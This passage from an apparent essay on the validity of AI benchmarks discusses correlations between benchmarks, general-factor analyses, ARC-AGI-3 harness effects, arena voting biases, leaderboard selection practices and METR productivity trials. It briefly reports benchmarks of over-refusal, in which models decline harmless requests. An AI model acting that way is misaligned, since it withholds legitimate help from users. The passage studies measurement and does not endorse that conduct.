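S is causal reasoning, F is skill with the multiple-choice format, and e is noise. Their variances, which measure how widely models differ in each part, are 1, 2 and 1, so the score has a variance of 4. An older multiple-choice test of causal reasoning shares S and F with the new one but has its own noise. The correlation between the two is the variance they share divided by the total:

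(1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75

Many benchmark authors would be glad to report that figure. Yet the correlation of either test with causal reasoning itself is only

1 / (√1 × √4) = 0.50

and with format skill it is 0.71. Both tests measure skill at multiple choice better than they measure causal reasoning, and the correlation between them gives no hint of this.

The group can find out by adding a test of something unrelated, such as recall of dates, and by writing a second version of each test in which models answer in their own words. If the skills and formats are all independent and have the same variances as before, the table looks like this (the diagonal gives each test's correlation with another test of the same kind):

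| | Causal, multiple choice | Dates, multiple choice | Causal, written | Dates, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dates, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Causal, written | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Dates, written | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The new test correlates 0.50 with a test of dates in the same format, but only 0.25 with a test of causal reasoning in a different format. If its scores mainly reflected causal reasoning, the second correlation would be larger. The two figures also show that half of the variance in the new test's scores comes from the format and a quarter from causal reasoning. The test's correlation with causal reasoning itself, which nobody has observed directly, is the square root of that quarter, or 0.50.

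This avoids the problem of nomic measurement only if the parts are independent, which they rarely are. If causal reasoning and recall of dates correlated 0.8 across models, the first row would be 0.75, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.20. The evidence that the two causal tests share anything specific to causal reasoning would then be the difference between 0.25 and 0.20. With 50 models, chance typically moves each of those correlations by about 0.13.

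### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Benchmark papers describe what they measure in loose and varying terms, so the researchers first sorted the benchmarks under 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median. They also dropped four that ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier large study, because the scoring could not recognise the format of the models' answers. Finally, they calculated how well each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks agreed in ranking the models.

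Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other. Safety benchmarks often did not, and many pairs labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. However, the capability benchmarks did badly at distinguishing one capability from another. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they agreed with each other. Only summarization was distinct, and that may be partly due to format, since at least one of its benchmarks counts word overlap with a reference summary.

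Desai and colleagues checked this against the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted a Rasch model twice, once with a single ability for each AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and used both versions to predict whether held-back answers were correct. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved the AUC by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark. Treating reasoning and knowledge as one ability therefore lowered the AUC no more than treating two reasoning benchmarks as measures of one ability.

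The clearest separation was between refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Fitting a separate ability for each improved the AUC by 0.062. But the two may not be distinct attributes. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as would be expected if the models differed only in how readily they refuse. A fit with one shared ability cannot represent two scores that move in opposite directions, so it would fail here even if a single tendency produced both.

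There was also evidence of the format effect that Campbell and Fiske worried about. The gender and race versions of one benchmark agreed better than two different benchmarks for gender bias did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). That comparison is less reliable because format and label overlap heavily. The reasoning benchmarks have fixed answers, while a language model judges the answers on most refusal benchmarks. A full multitrait-multimethod table would include every attribute in every format, but published benchmarks don't cover all of those combinations.

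The method can still reveal that an individual benchmark may not measure what it is meant to. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed better with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Companies often publish this accuracy figure as their only bias result for a new model.

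Desai and colleagues do not take weak agreement between benchmarks as proof that they are badly constructed. A safety concept may have several parts that need not go together, just as the Apgar score for newborns adds up five separate signs. They found much the same patterns when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. Their most important caveat is that they did not account for a single general ability that might raise scores on every benchmark.

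Bridgman's rule would, awkwardly, give "reasoning" and "knowledge" the same meaning when applied to these benchmarks. A follower of Bridgman could accept that and wait for the scores to diverge. But anyone who believes the benchmarks measure different things needs evidence other than the correlations.

### One factor behind most of the scores

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers often measure the strength of such a factor by calculating the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this sum typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation.

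Several analyses have found higher shares for AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used published scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both used results from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on models from many companies. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a discontinued public ranking of open models that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had also used in 2024.

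| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance the factors explain) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Two pairs of these five confirmations share a source, so the five are not independent. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are also adapted copies of a few base models (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *AI Cartography*), so thousands of entries contain much less information than thousands of unrelated models would.

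Nor does the share add much to the correlations themselves. If every pair among K tests correlates r, the share of the first factor is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Zhu's 12 benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79. The formula therefore gives 81 percent, close to the 79 percent he found. Five benchmarks with the same average correlation would give 83 percent, so a short list of tests looks more unified than a long one even when the tests are equally correlated.

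Researchers agree much less about the second factor. In Krakauer's data it accounts for 7 percent of the variance and separates grade-school arithmetic and short programs from harder mathematics and science. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data as their own, in which the second factor combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Its author named the factor "Claudiness" because this profile is common among Claude models. Zhu's second factor failed the usual test, which compares factors with those in random data of the same size, and it accounted for less variance than a single benchmark would. The second factor seems to depend heavily on which benchmarks and models a study includes.

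Krakauer also reports that the first factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent for models released up to March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, and he treats it as provisional. Zhu's larger sample from July 2026 gives little sign that the general factor has split into several.

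### General ability or common causes

The general factor may be a real ability that models use in every test, much as Spearman thought g was in people. Its predictive power supports this. When Zhu held out each of four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tool use, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77 percent of the variation in its scores.

But common training and test design can produce the same correlations without a general ability. Godfrey Thomson objected to Spearman in 1916 that tests correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each test uses a random 600. Two tests will then have about 360 skills in common and correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6, even though there is no general ability. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers optimise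 them for the same well-known benchmarks. Larger and later models also tend to do better at everything.

Kearns tried to separate capability from size. His data were scores on 19 kinds of puzzle from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical expressions to spotting sarcasm. He compared two existing approaches with a model of his own. An ordinary factor model explains the scores by a few capabilities plus errors specific to each puzzle type, and knows nothing about the size of the language models. Another approach extracts capabilities without allowing for such errors and then uses them to predict scores on other tasks. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" allows for the errors and makes each capability θ depend on the number of parameters n:

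θ = w·log n + u

Here w is the effect of size on that capability, and u is the part of the capability that size does not explain. A logistic curve with a floor for lucky guesses turns the capabilities into scores.

In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance and tracked size fairly closely (R² = 0.47). Kearns's own model instead had three factors, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent. He concludes that size produced the illusion of a general factor.

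Kearns's results don't support so strong a conclusion. When he used the logistic curve but left size out, he got almost the same three shares, 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor broke up because he changed the link function, not because he accounted for size. The choice of link function thus affects how many capabilities models seem to have, even though it looked like a matter of convention when it set the gaps between them. The new factors still track size, and after Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between puzzle types fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

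The predictions also support Kearns's model less strongly than the average errors suggest. Kearns hid one puzzle type at a time, fitted each approach with the lower 80 percent of that type's scores and predicted the rest. His model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for the approach without specific errors and 3.56 for size alone. It beat the approach without specific errors on 12 of the 19 puzzle types, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of the average advantage came from a single type. The poor result for size alone is more informative because it suggests that the scores contain a good deal of information that parameter counts do not.

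Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. A structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a single general factor. So each benchmark measures something the others don't, but that may be its format as easily as its subject, since no benchmark came in two formats. Even with the best structures, answers within some groups of questions were more correlated than the factors could explain.

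Most developers of leading models don't publish the models' sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu's general factor tracked release date about as well as Kearns's tracked size (an R² of 0.51). Removing the trend over time cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with 96 models the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to over 30 percentage points.

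Differences in release date alone can create correlations between skills. Suppose that two skills each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated among models from the same month, and that progress from month to month raises both equally, adding a variance of 4 to each. Across all months the skills will correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, even though they don't correlate within any month. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and arithmetic would rise together, largely because both improve with age. Both abilities would still be real, but a high correlation between a new arithmetic test and an old vocabulary test would be poor evidence that the new test measures arithmetic.

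Both readings of the general factor are therefore partly right, and they are compatible, since increasing a model's size and training text may itself produce a general ability. Training a model only on causal problems would test the readings in a way that correlations between finished models cannot. If the training improved a general ability, the model's scores should rise even on distant subjects, whereas if Thomson is right, they should rise only on subjects that share skills with causal problems.

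For the group with the new test, the consequence is the same on either reading. A correlation of 0.8 with an older test of causal reasoning sounds impressive, but it is about what two arbitrary benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard would show, and a geography quiz might do as well. The group can work out how much agreement remains once the general factor is accounted for. Suppose that the old and new tests correlate 0.85 with each other and 0.90 each with the general factor. The general factor alone would make them correlate 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the correlation that remains after removing it is

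(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

This small remainder is the only part that could be specific to causal reasoning, and a shared format could produce it too.

Zhu proposes two checks for a new benchmark. The first is whether it separates from the general factor after the trend over time is removed. The second is whether several factors extracted from the other benchmarks predict its scores better than the plain average of those benchmarks does. His economic benchmarks failed the first check. On the second, three factors explained 81 percent of the variation in held-out scores, compared with 77 percent for the average. But the factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, and prediction methods based on decision trees reversed the result. The leaderboard scores seem to reflect more than one dimension, but not one specific to economic work. Both checks use only the leaderboard's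 scores, so they can show that a new test adds something but can't identify what it adds.

### One model and two harnesses

Regnault's test requires only that instruments of one type agree, which is less than Campbell and Fiske's table requires. To apply it to a benchmark, one can run the same model on the same questions with a different harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games with no instructions. A model has to discover the rules and goals by playing, and it scores well if it needs few actions compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 percent with its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness, published on the same day. Those headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons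 before acting. The full results are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations.

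OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. Sol had to work out the game again at every move and gradually lost the record of its early moves. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

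If ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure a single quantity, Astra's ability to learn an unfamiliar game, and the harness only presents the games, then the benchmark fails Regnault's test badly. Astra's scores with the two harnesses differ by 36 points, even when both runs use maximum effort.

ARC Prize answers that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. On this view, Astra with only its notes and Astra with its reasoning preserved are different systems, and nobody should expect them to get the same score. A person who forgot his thoughts after every move and had to rely on a notebook would also play worse, and that would not mean the game was flawed.

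Explaining every disagreement this way, however, would be too easy and would invite Hempel's complaint about multiplying concepts. The explanation is worth keeping if it predicts something further. If memory explains the gap, the gap should be small at the start of a game and grow as the game goes on. Two teams that build a notes-only harness from the same written description should also get the same score, which is the kind of agreement Regnault looked for.

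Some of the evidence fits. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with its memory preserved. The first row of the table is harder to explain. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. Perhaps the summaries account for most of the gain, or perhaps the setting does not switch off all reasoning. Because the Provider Adapter changes both features at once, we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

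Desai and colleagues found a clear case of instrument failure. The instructions in bAbI, one of the benchmarks they dropped, require a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions they used require a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions and answers "west" gets no marks, and 47 of their 53 models scored zero on all 52 questions. Nobody testing whether a model can find its way around a building wants the result to depend on whether it ignores a faulty instruction. Memory is different, because some people who use ARC-AGI-3 scores care about what a model can do without help and others care about what it does as a finished product.

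Using the same harness for every model does not make a comparison neutral either. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than it handicaps a model trained to keep good notes. The human players who set the standard for ARC-AGI-3 also kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize replies that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions. That is a reasonable requirement for such a system, but it means the score partly measures note-taking.

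Whichever harness people prefer, they have to use the same one for both models in a comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the figures that spread most widely after Astra's launch were Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, a gap of 92 points. TNW had itself printed them side by side. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points.

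## What informal impressions of models can establish

The group with the invented test of causal reasoning also points out that its ranking matches the impressions of people who have used the three models. Early thermometer makers relied on similar support when they first trusted thermoscopes that agreed with how warm things felt to the touch. But how warm water feels doesn't depend on thermometer readings, whereas a person's impression of a model may be partly influenced by its published scores.

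There is a good case for taking informal impressions seriously. People who use a model every day give it work that no benchmark author chose, such as their own broken code or a contract with half the pages missing. If model C has only memorised stock questions about barometers, that won't help it much with such work. Many impressions also predate the benchmark. A tester who decided in March that C reasons better than B cannot have been influenced by a benchmark released in June.

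Users sometimes notice that a high score looks wrong, too. In April 2025 Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, people were confused because they didn't find Maverick that good. The leaderboard's operators then explained, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters. The public had been using a different version. Users could not have known this, but they were right that the rank did not fit the model they had.

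We can't tell from one success how often such doubts are right, since nobody counts how often users call a model overrated and turn out to be wrong. The misleading rank also came from impressions, those of the voters. People who had used Maverick for their own work reached a different verdict from people who had compared its answers with a rival's, so how someone forms an impression matters a good deal.

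### What else an impression responds to

A confident, well-organised answer can make a better impression than a correct one. Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the question, reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one case the winning answer included a made-up quotation from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Choosing between the answers by coin toss would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so taken at face value, the votes contained no information about what Surge counts as a good answer. Yet large numbers of votes produce stable rankings. If the 500 votes were typical, voters must largely agree with each other about something other than correctness.

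Users also differ in what they want. A programmer and a novelist may disagree about model C because it is better at one kind of work than the other. In that case both are right, and their impressions are not estimates of a single value.

The most awkward objection for the group is that its testers may have seen the scores first. Suppose that a test measures nothing at all, and that each tester's impression of a model is the sum of two unrelated parts that vary equally, the model's published score and the tester's own experience. Impressions will then correlate with scores at

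1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

although the test is worthless. The testers needn't be dishonest for this to happen. Someone who has read that C scored 88 percent may put its mistakes down to a badly worded question, and put the same mistakes by A down to A.

### Votes between anonymous answers

Preference arenas deal with this last objection by hiding the models' names. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and is now a company called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluators, counts the hidden names and the variety of users' prompts among the method's strengths, but warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there.

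Arena could simply count how often each model wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look too good. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. If p is the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B, and each model has a strength β, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_A − β_B

Arena ratings use the Rasch curve, with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. An arena therefore needs no answer key, but the size of the gaps between models still depends on the choice of curve. The method also assumes that strengths are transitive, so that a model that beats B will beat everything B beats, and that chains of contests connect all the models.

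Published ratings follow the style of chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of d points means that voters prefer the leader with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Iranian news agency Mehr reported Arena's main text ranking for 21 August 2026, which drew on more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models (Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1508 points. Two days earlier, OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 18th with 1482. On the rating scale used in chess, a 26-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 54 percent of the time. Sol came seventh in the separate web development ranking with its own coding harness, so its standing also depends on what people use it for.

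Hiding the names prevents voters from relying on a model's reputation, provided that its answers don't give it away, and Arena filters out votes where they do. Other influences remain. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the effects of response style differ between search and ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that its site turns into contests partway through, and it found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the equation, which in simplified form becomes

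ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_A − β_B + γL + δS

L indicates that model A is on the left, and S indicates whether A or B has the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The fit estimates γ and δ along with the models' strengths. If γ were 0.1, for example, the left-hand answer would win 52.5 percent of contests between equally strong models, and the correction would keep that advantage from raising any model's rating.

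Such a term removes only a bias that somebody has thought of and recorded. Somebody must also decide what counts as a bias. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, but a clear layout may well make it more useful. An arena meant to measure how much people like a model's answers should leave the effect of layout in, while the group with the causal reasoning test should take it out. According to Mehr News, Arena added a factuality measure in 2026 that extracts claims from answers and checks them, which suggests that votes did not already capture accuracy.

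### Benchmarks checked against votes

Votes take time to collect, so developers have built faster substitutes and defended them by pointing to their agreement with the votes. One example from 2024 is ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts on which a language model judges the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives its correlation with Chatbot Arena as 98.6 percent. A newer example is AutoEval, which Arena released on 30 July 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*). It is a reward model, a model that scores each answer, and was trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena reports that it predicts human preferences for text 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading language models acting as judges.

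These figures show that the substitutes track votes. Someone who wants to show that a new benchmark measures reasoning needs a further link, between votes and reasoning, and correlations do not carry over from one link to the next. Suppose that a new test correlates 0.7 with arena ratings, and that arena ratings correlate 0.7 with causal reasoning. The test's own correlation with causal reasoning could then lie anywhere between

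0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02

and 1. Both links look respectable, but together they are compatible with a test that has nothing to do with causal reasoning.

A high correlation across existing models can also break down once developers start training for the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same amount of data, varying how much of it came from the arena. When the arena's share rose from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and isn't representative of the arena. Whether or not Arena is right, the result is a problem for anyone who validates a benchmark against an arena. If Arena is right, a correlation of 98.6 percent was not enough to make ArenaHard a fair substitute. If it is wrong, training on arena data probably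 raises arena ratings too, without a matching gain elsewhere.

### Choosing the best of many versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined about two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Their main finding was that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model on the leaderboard under false names, then published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

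If a company tests N versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will on average be too high as an estimate of the typical version. The size of the effect depends on N and on the spread s of the ratings, meaning their standard deviation. For bell-shaped ratings, the best of 10 is on average about 1.54s above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.87s and the best of 50 about 2.25s. The paper gives two different figures for the gain in its simulations, and Arena gives a third. Dividing each gain by the matching multiple shows how much spread it implies:

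| Source | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Arena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

Arena complained that its critics had picked the spread arbitrarily, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. But Arena's own figure of 11 points seems to account for little besides luck in the voting, even though the versions a company tests usually aren't identical. Arena assumed 3,000 votes, and a rating from 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical versions would therefore look about 14 points too good, which is close to Arena's figure.

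Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, which is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish will still publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, though even these margins overlap slightly.

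Arena's better argument is that when the versions really differ, private testing helps a company find its best one, as a good benchmark should. This is fair if "best" means the version that voters like most, but it is less reassuring to someone who reads the rating as a measure of capability. If style accounts for half of the variation in the versions' appeal, on average half of the appeal the company gains by picking the top version also comes from style.

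The two sides were also closer than they sounded on the share of open models. Arena accused its critics of counting only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard as open models, and said the true share was 40.9 percent. The paper's estimates are 8.9 percent of the data for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models that publish only their weights, a total of 38.6 percent. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the point he found most interesting, that companies could quietly withdraw the versions that did worse.

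Since then, Arena has changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began to label a score "preliminary" if people had voted on the model before its release, until enough new votes came in. New votes played no part in the choice of version, so they gradually remove the effect of luck. At that point the company, then called LMArena, still showed high-rated models to voters more often. Its April 2026 policy gives models roughly equal odds of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading models. The policy also requires a company that launches a model on the site before general release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical, which would rule out a repeat of Maverick in those cases. But Arena still lets companies test several versions privately, reports the results only to them, and lets them withdraw versions, so a company can still choose the version voters like most.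 That company is also likely to be an Arena customer, since Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026 (Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*).

### Feeling faster

Votes show what people prefer, but seldom whether they are right. METR, which publishes the time horizons, has compared developers' impressions of AI with measured task times. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR (2026)). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had. They overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they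 must have felt roughly 20 percent faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero (−38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent). Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* against posts that presented the 18 percent as a finding, because METR considers the data unreliable.

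METR had trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

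Withholding tasks from a trial can make it understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 percent of the time overall. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show a saving of only about 7 percent.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low. This inference relies on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave some reason to doubt their judgement of speed. But the inference could still hold, because developers may overestimate the time AI saves them on every task and still know which tasks it saves the most time on.

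The same distinction explains why the first trial doesn't directly test impressions of capability. The developers judged how long their own work would have taken without AI, which they never observed for the same task. They did not judge whether one model was better than another. A very capable model can slow down an expert who has to explain the project to it and check its work. Even if everyone overestimated the benefit of AI by 40 points, comparisons between models would be unaffected if the error was the same for each model. The trial does show that experience and daily use don't guarantee an accurate impression, even of something as simple as elapsed time.

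People find it especially hard to put numbers on such impressions. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Two of these questions should have given nearly the same result but did not. The median answer to a question about speed was 3 times. METR found public work by two of the seven people who had claimed the most extreme gains in value, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

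METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Their work may have differed, but METR leans weakly towards thinking that they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers. If so, a published result changed what people reported about their own experience. This may have made their answers more accurate, but it also meant the answers were no longer an independent check on the trial.

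Companies nevertheless use informal impressions as evidence. METR notes that Anthropic's safety reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 include staff surveys with fewer than 20 respondents, and that the report on Claude Mythos includes a poll of 130 people conducted on the company's chat system. Such surveys are cheap and can cover work that no benchmark does. METR recommends defining the question more carefully, asking enough people, and giving priority to managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work.

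### When impressions carry weight

The group with the causal reasoning test could make its testers' impressions much better evidence, first by hiding the models' names, as arenas do. Each tester would write questions from their own work, without seeing the test, and compare unlabelled answers from models A, B and C. Because a familiar style can give a model away, the group should put the answers into a common format and ask testers to guess which model wrote each one. The blinding has worked if they guess no better than chance.

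The testers should also record their rankings before they see any scores, including those on older benchmarks. This is difficult for a well-known model, since its maker usually publishes scores on the day of release. The group would need testers with early access, or models obscure enough that the testers haven't read about them. A dated ranking that later matches the test is stronger evidence than a favourable remark from someone who has already seen the results.

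Several judges are better than one if their errors are independent. Suppose that each tester picks the better of two models 60 percent of the time. A majority of 15 independent testers will pick it about 79 percent of the time. But if all 15 share a weakness for confident answers, their errors will go together. The number of independent judges to which n correlated judges are equivalent, for the purpose of averaging out noise, is

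n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 testers are worth about three. The group should therefore ask people from different fields, and keep them from discussing the models until they have all written down their answers.

Finally, some of the tasks should have answers that testers can check later. A tester might compare two explanations of why a machine keeps failing, choose one, and learn the next week which repair worked. Suppose testers do this for 100 pairs of answers, each with exactly one right answer. A tester who chose correctly 80 times has shown an ability to recognise good causal reasoning, but 52 correct choices would be little better than guessing, however strong the tester's impressions felt. The group could then give more weight to the first tester's judgement on similar questions that nobody can check.

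## Whether outcomes in the world give an independent check

Whether a repaired machine runs doesn't depend on what people think of the model that explained the fault, or on that model's benchmark scores. Outcomes like this seem to be the evidence that the group with the invented test of causal reasoning lacks. Its older benchmarks may share errors with the new test, and its testers may have seen the scores. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and the outcome depends on much besides the model's reasoning.

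### Criteria and constructs

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between claims about a criterion and claims about a construct. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as the share of questions in a particular algebra textbook that a model gets right. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is something people can only infer. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that is fairly direct evidence that it can answer the textbook's questions, because the two draw on overlapping techniques. The claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs more evidence.

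They show how the burden grows by taking several claims that people might base on a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model will do well on more questions of this kind | The questions cover the subjects fairly, and the result holds in any other conditions the claim extends to |
| The model would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | Also, GPQA scores predict exam results |
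| The model can diagnose patients accurately | Also, GPQA scores predict accurate diagnosis or, failing that, an established theory connects scientific with medical reasoning |
| The model reasons well in general | Also, the scores agree with other measures of reasoning, differ from measures of memory, and reflect the parts that reasoning is supposed to have |

If GPQA scores reliably predicted which models diagnose accurately, a hospital could use them to pick a model without settling what medical reasoning is. Checking scores against outcomes therefore avoids the circle of meaning, but only for claims about those outcomes. The group that wants to use the words "causal reasoning" still needs the evidence in the last row.

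A criterion can also share a benchmark's faults. Salaudeen and colleagues call human experts' accuracy on GPQA a strong external criterion, but the experts answered the same questions as the models, so an ambiguous question could mislead both.

### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Many researchers worried that the models would help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether access to models affects how well people do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience.

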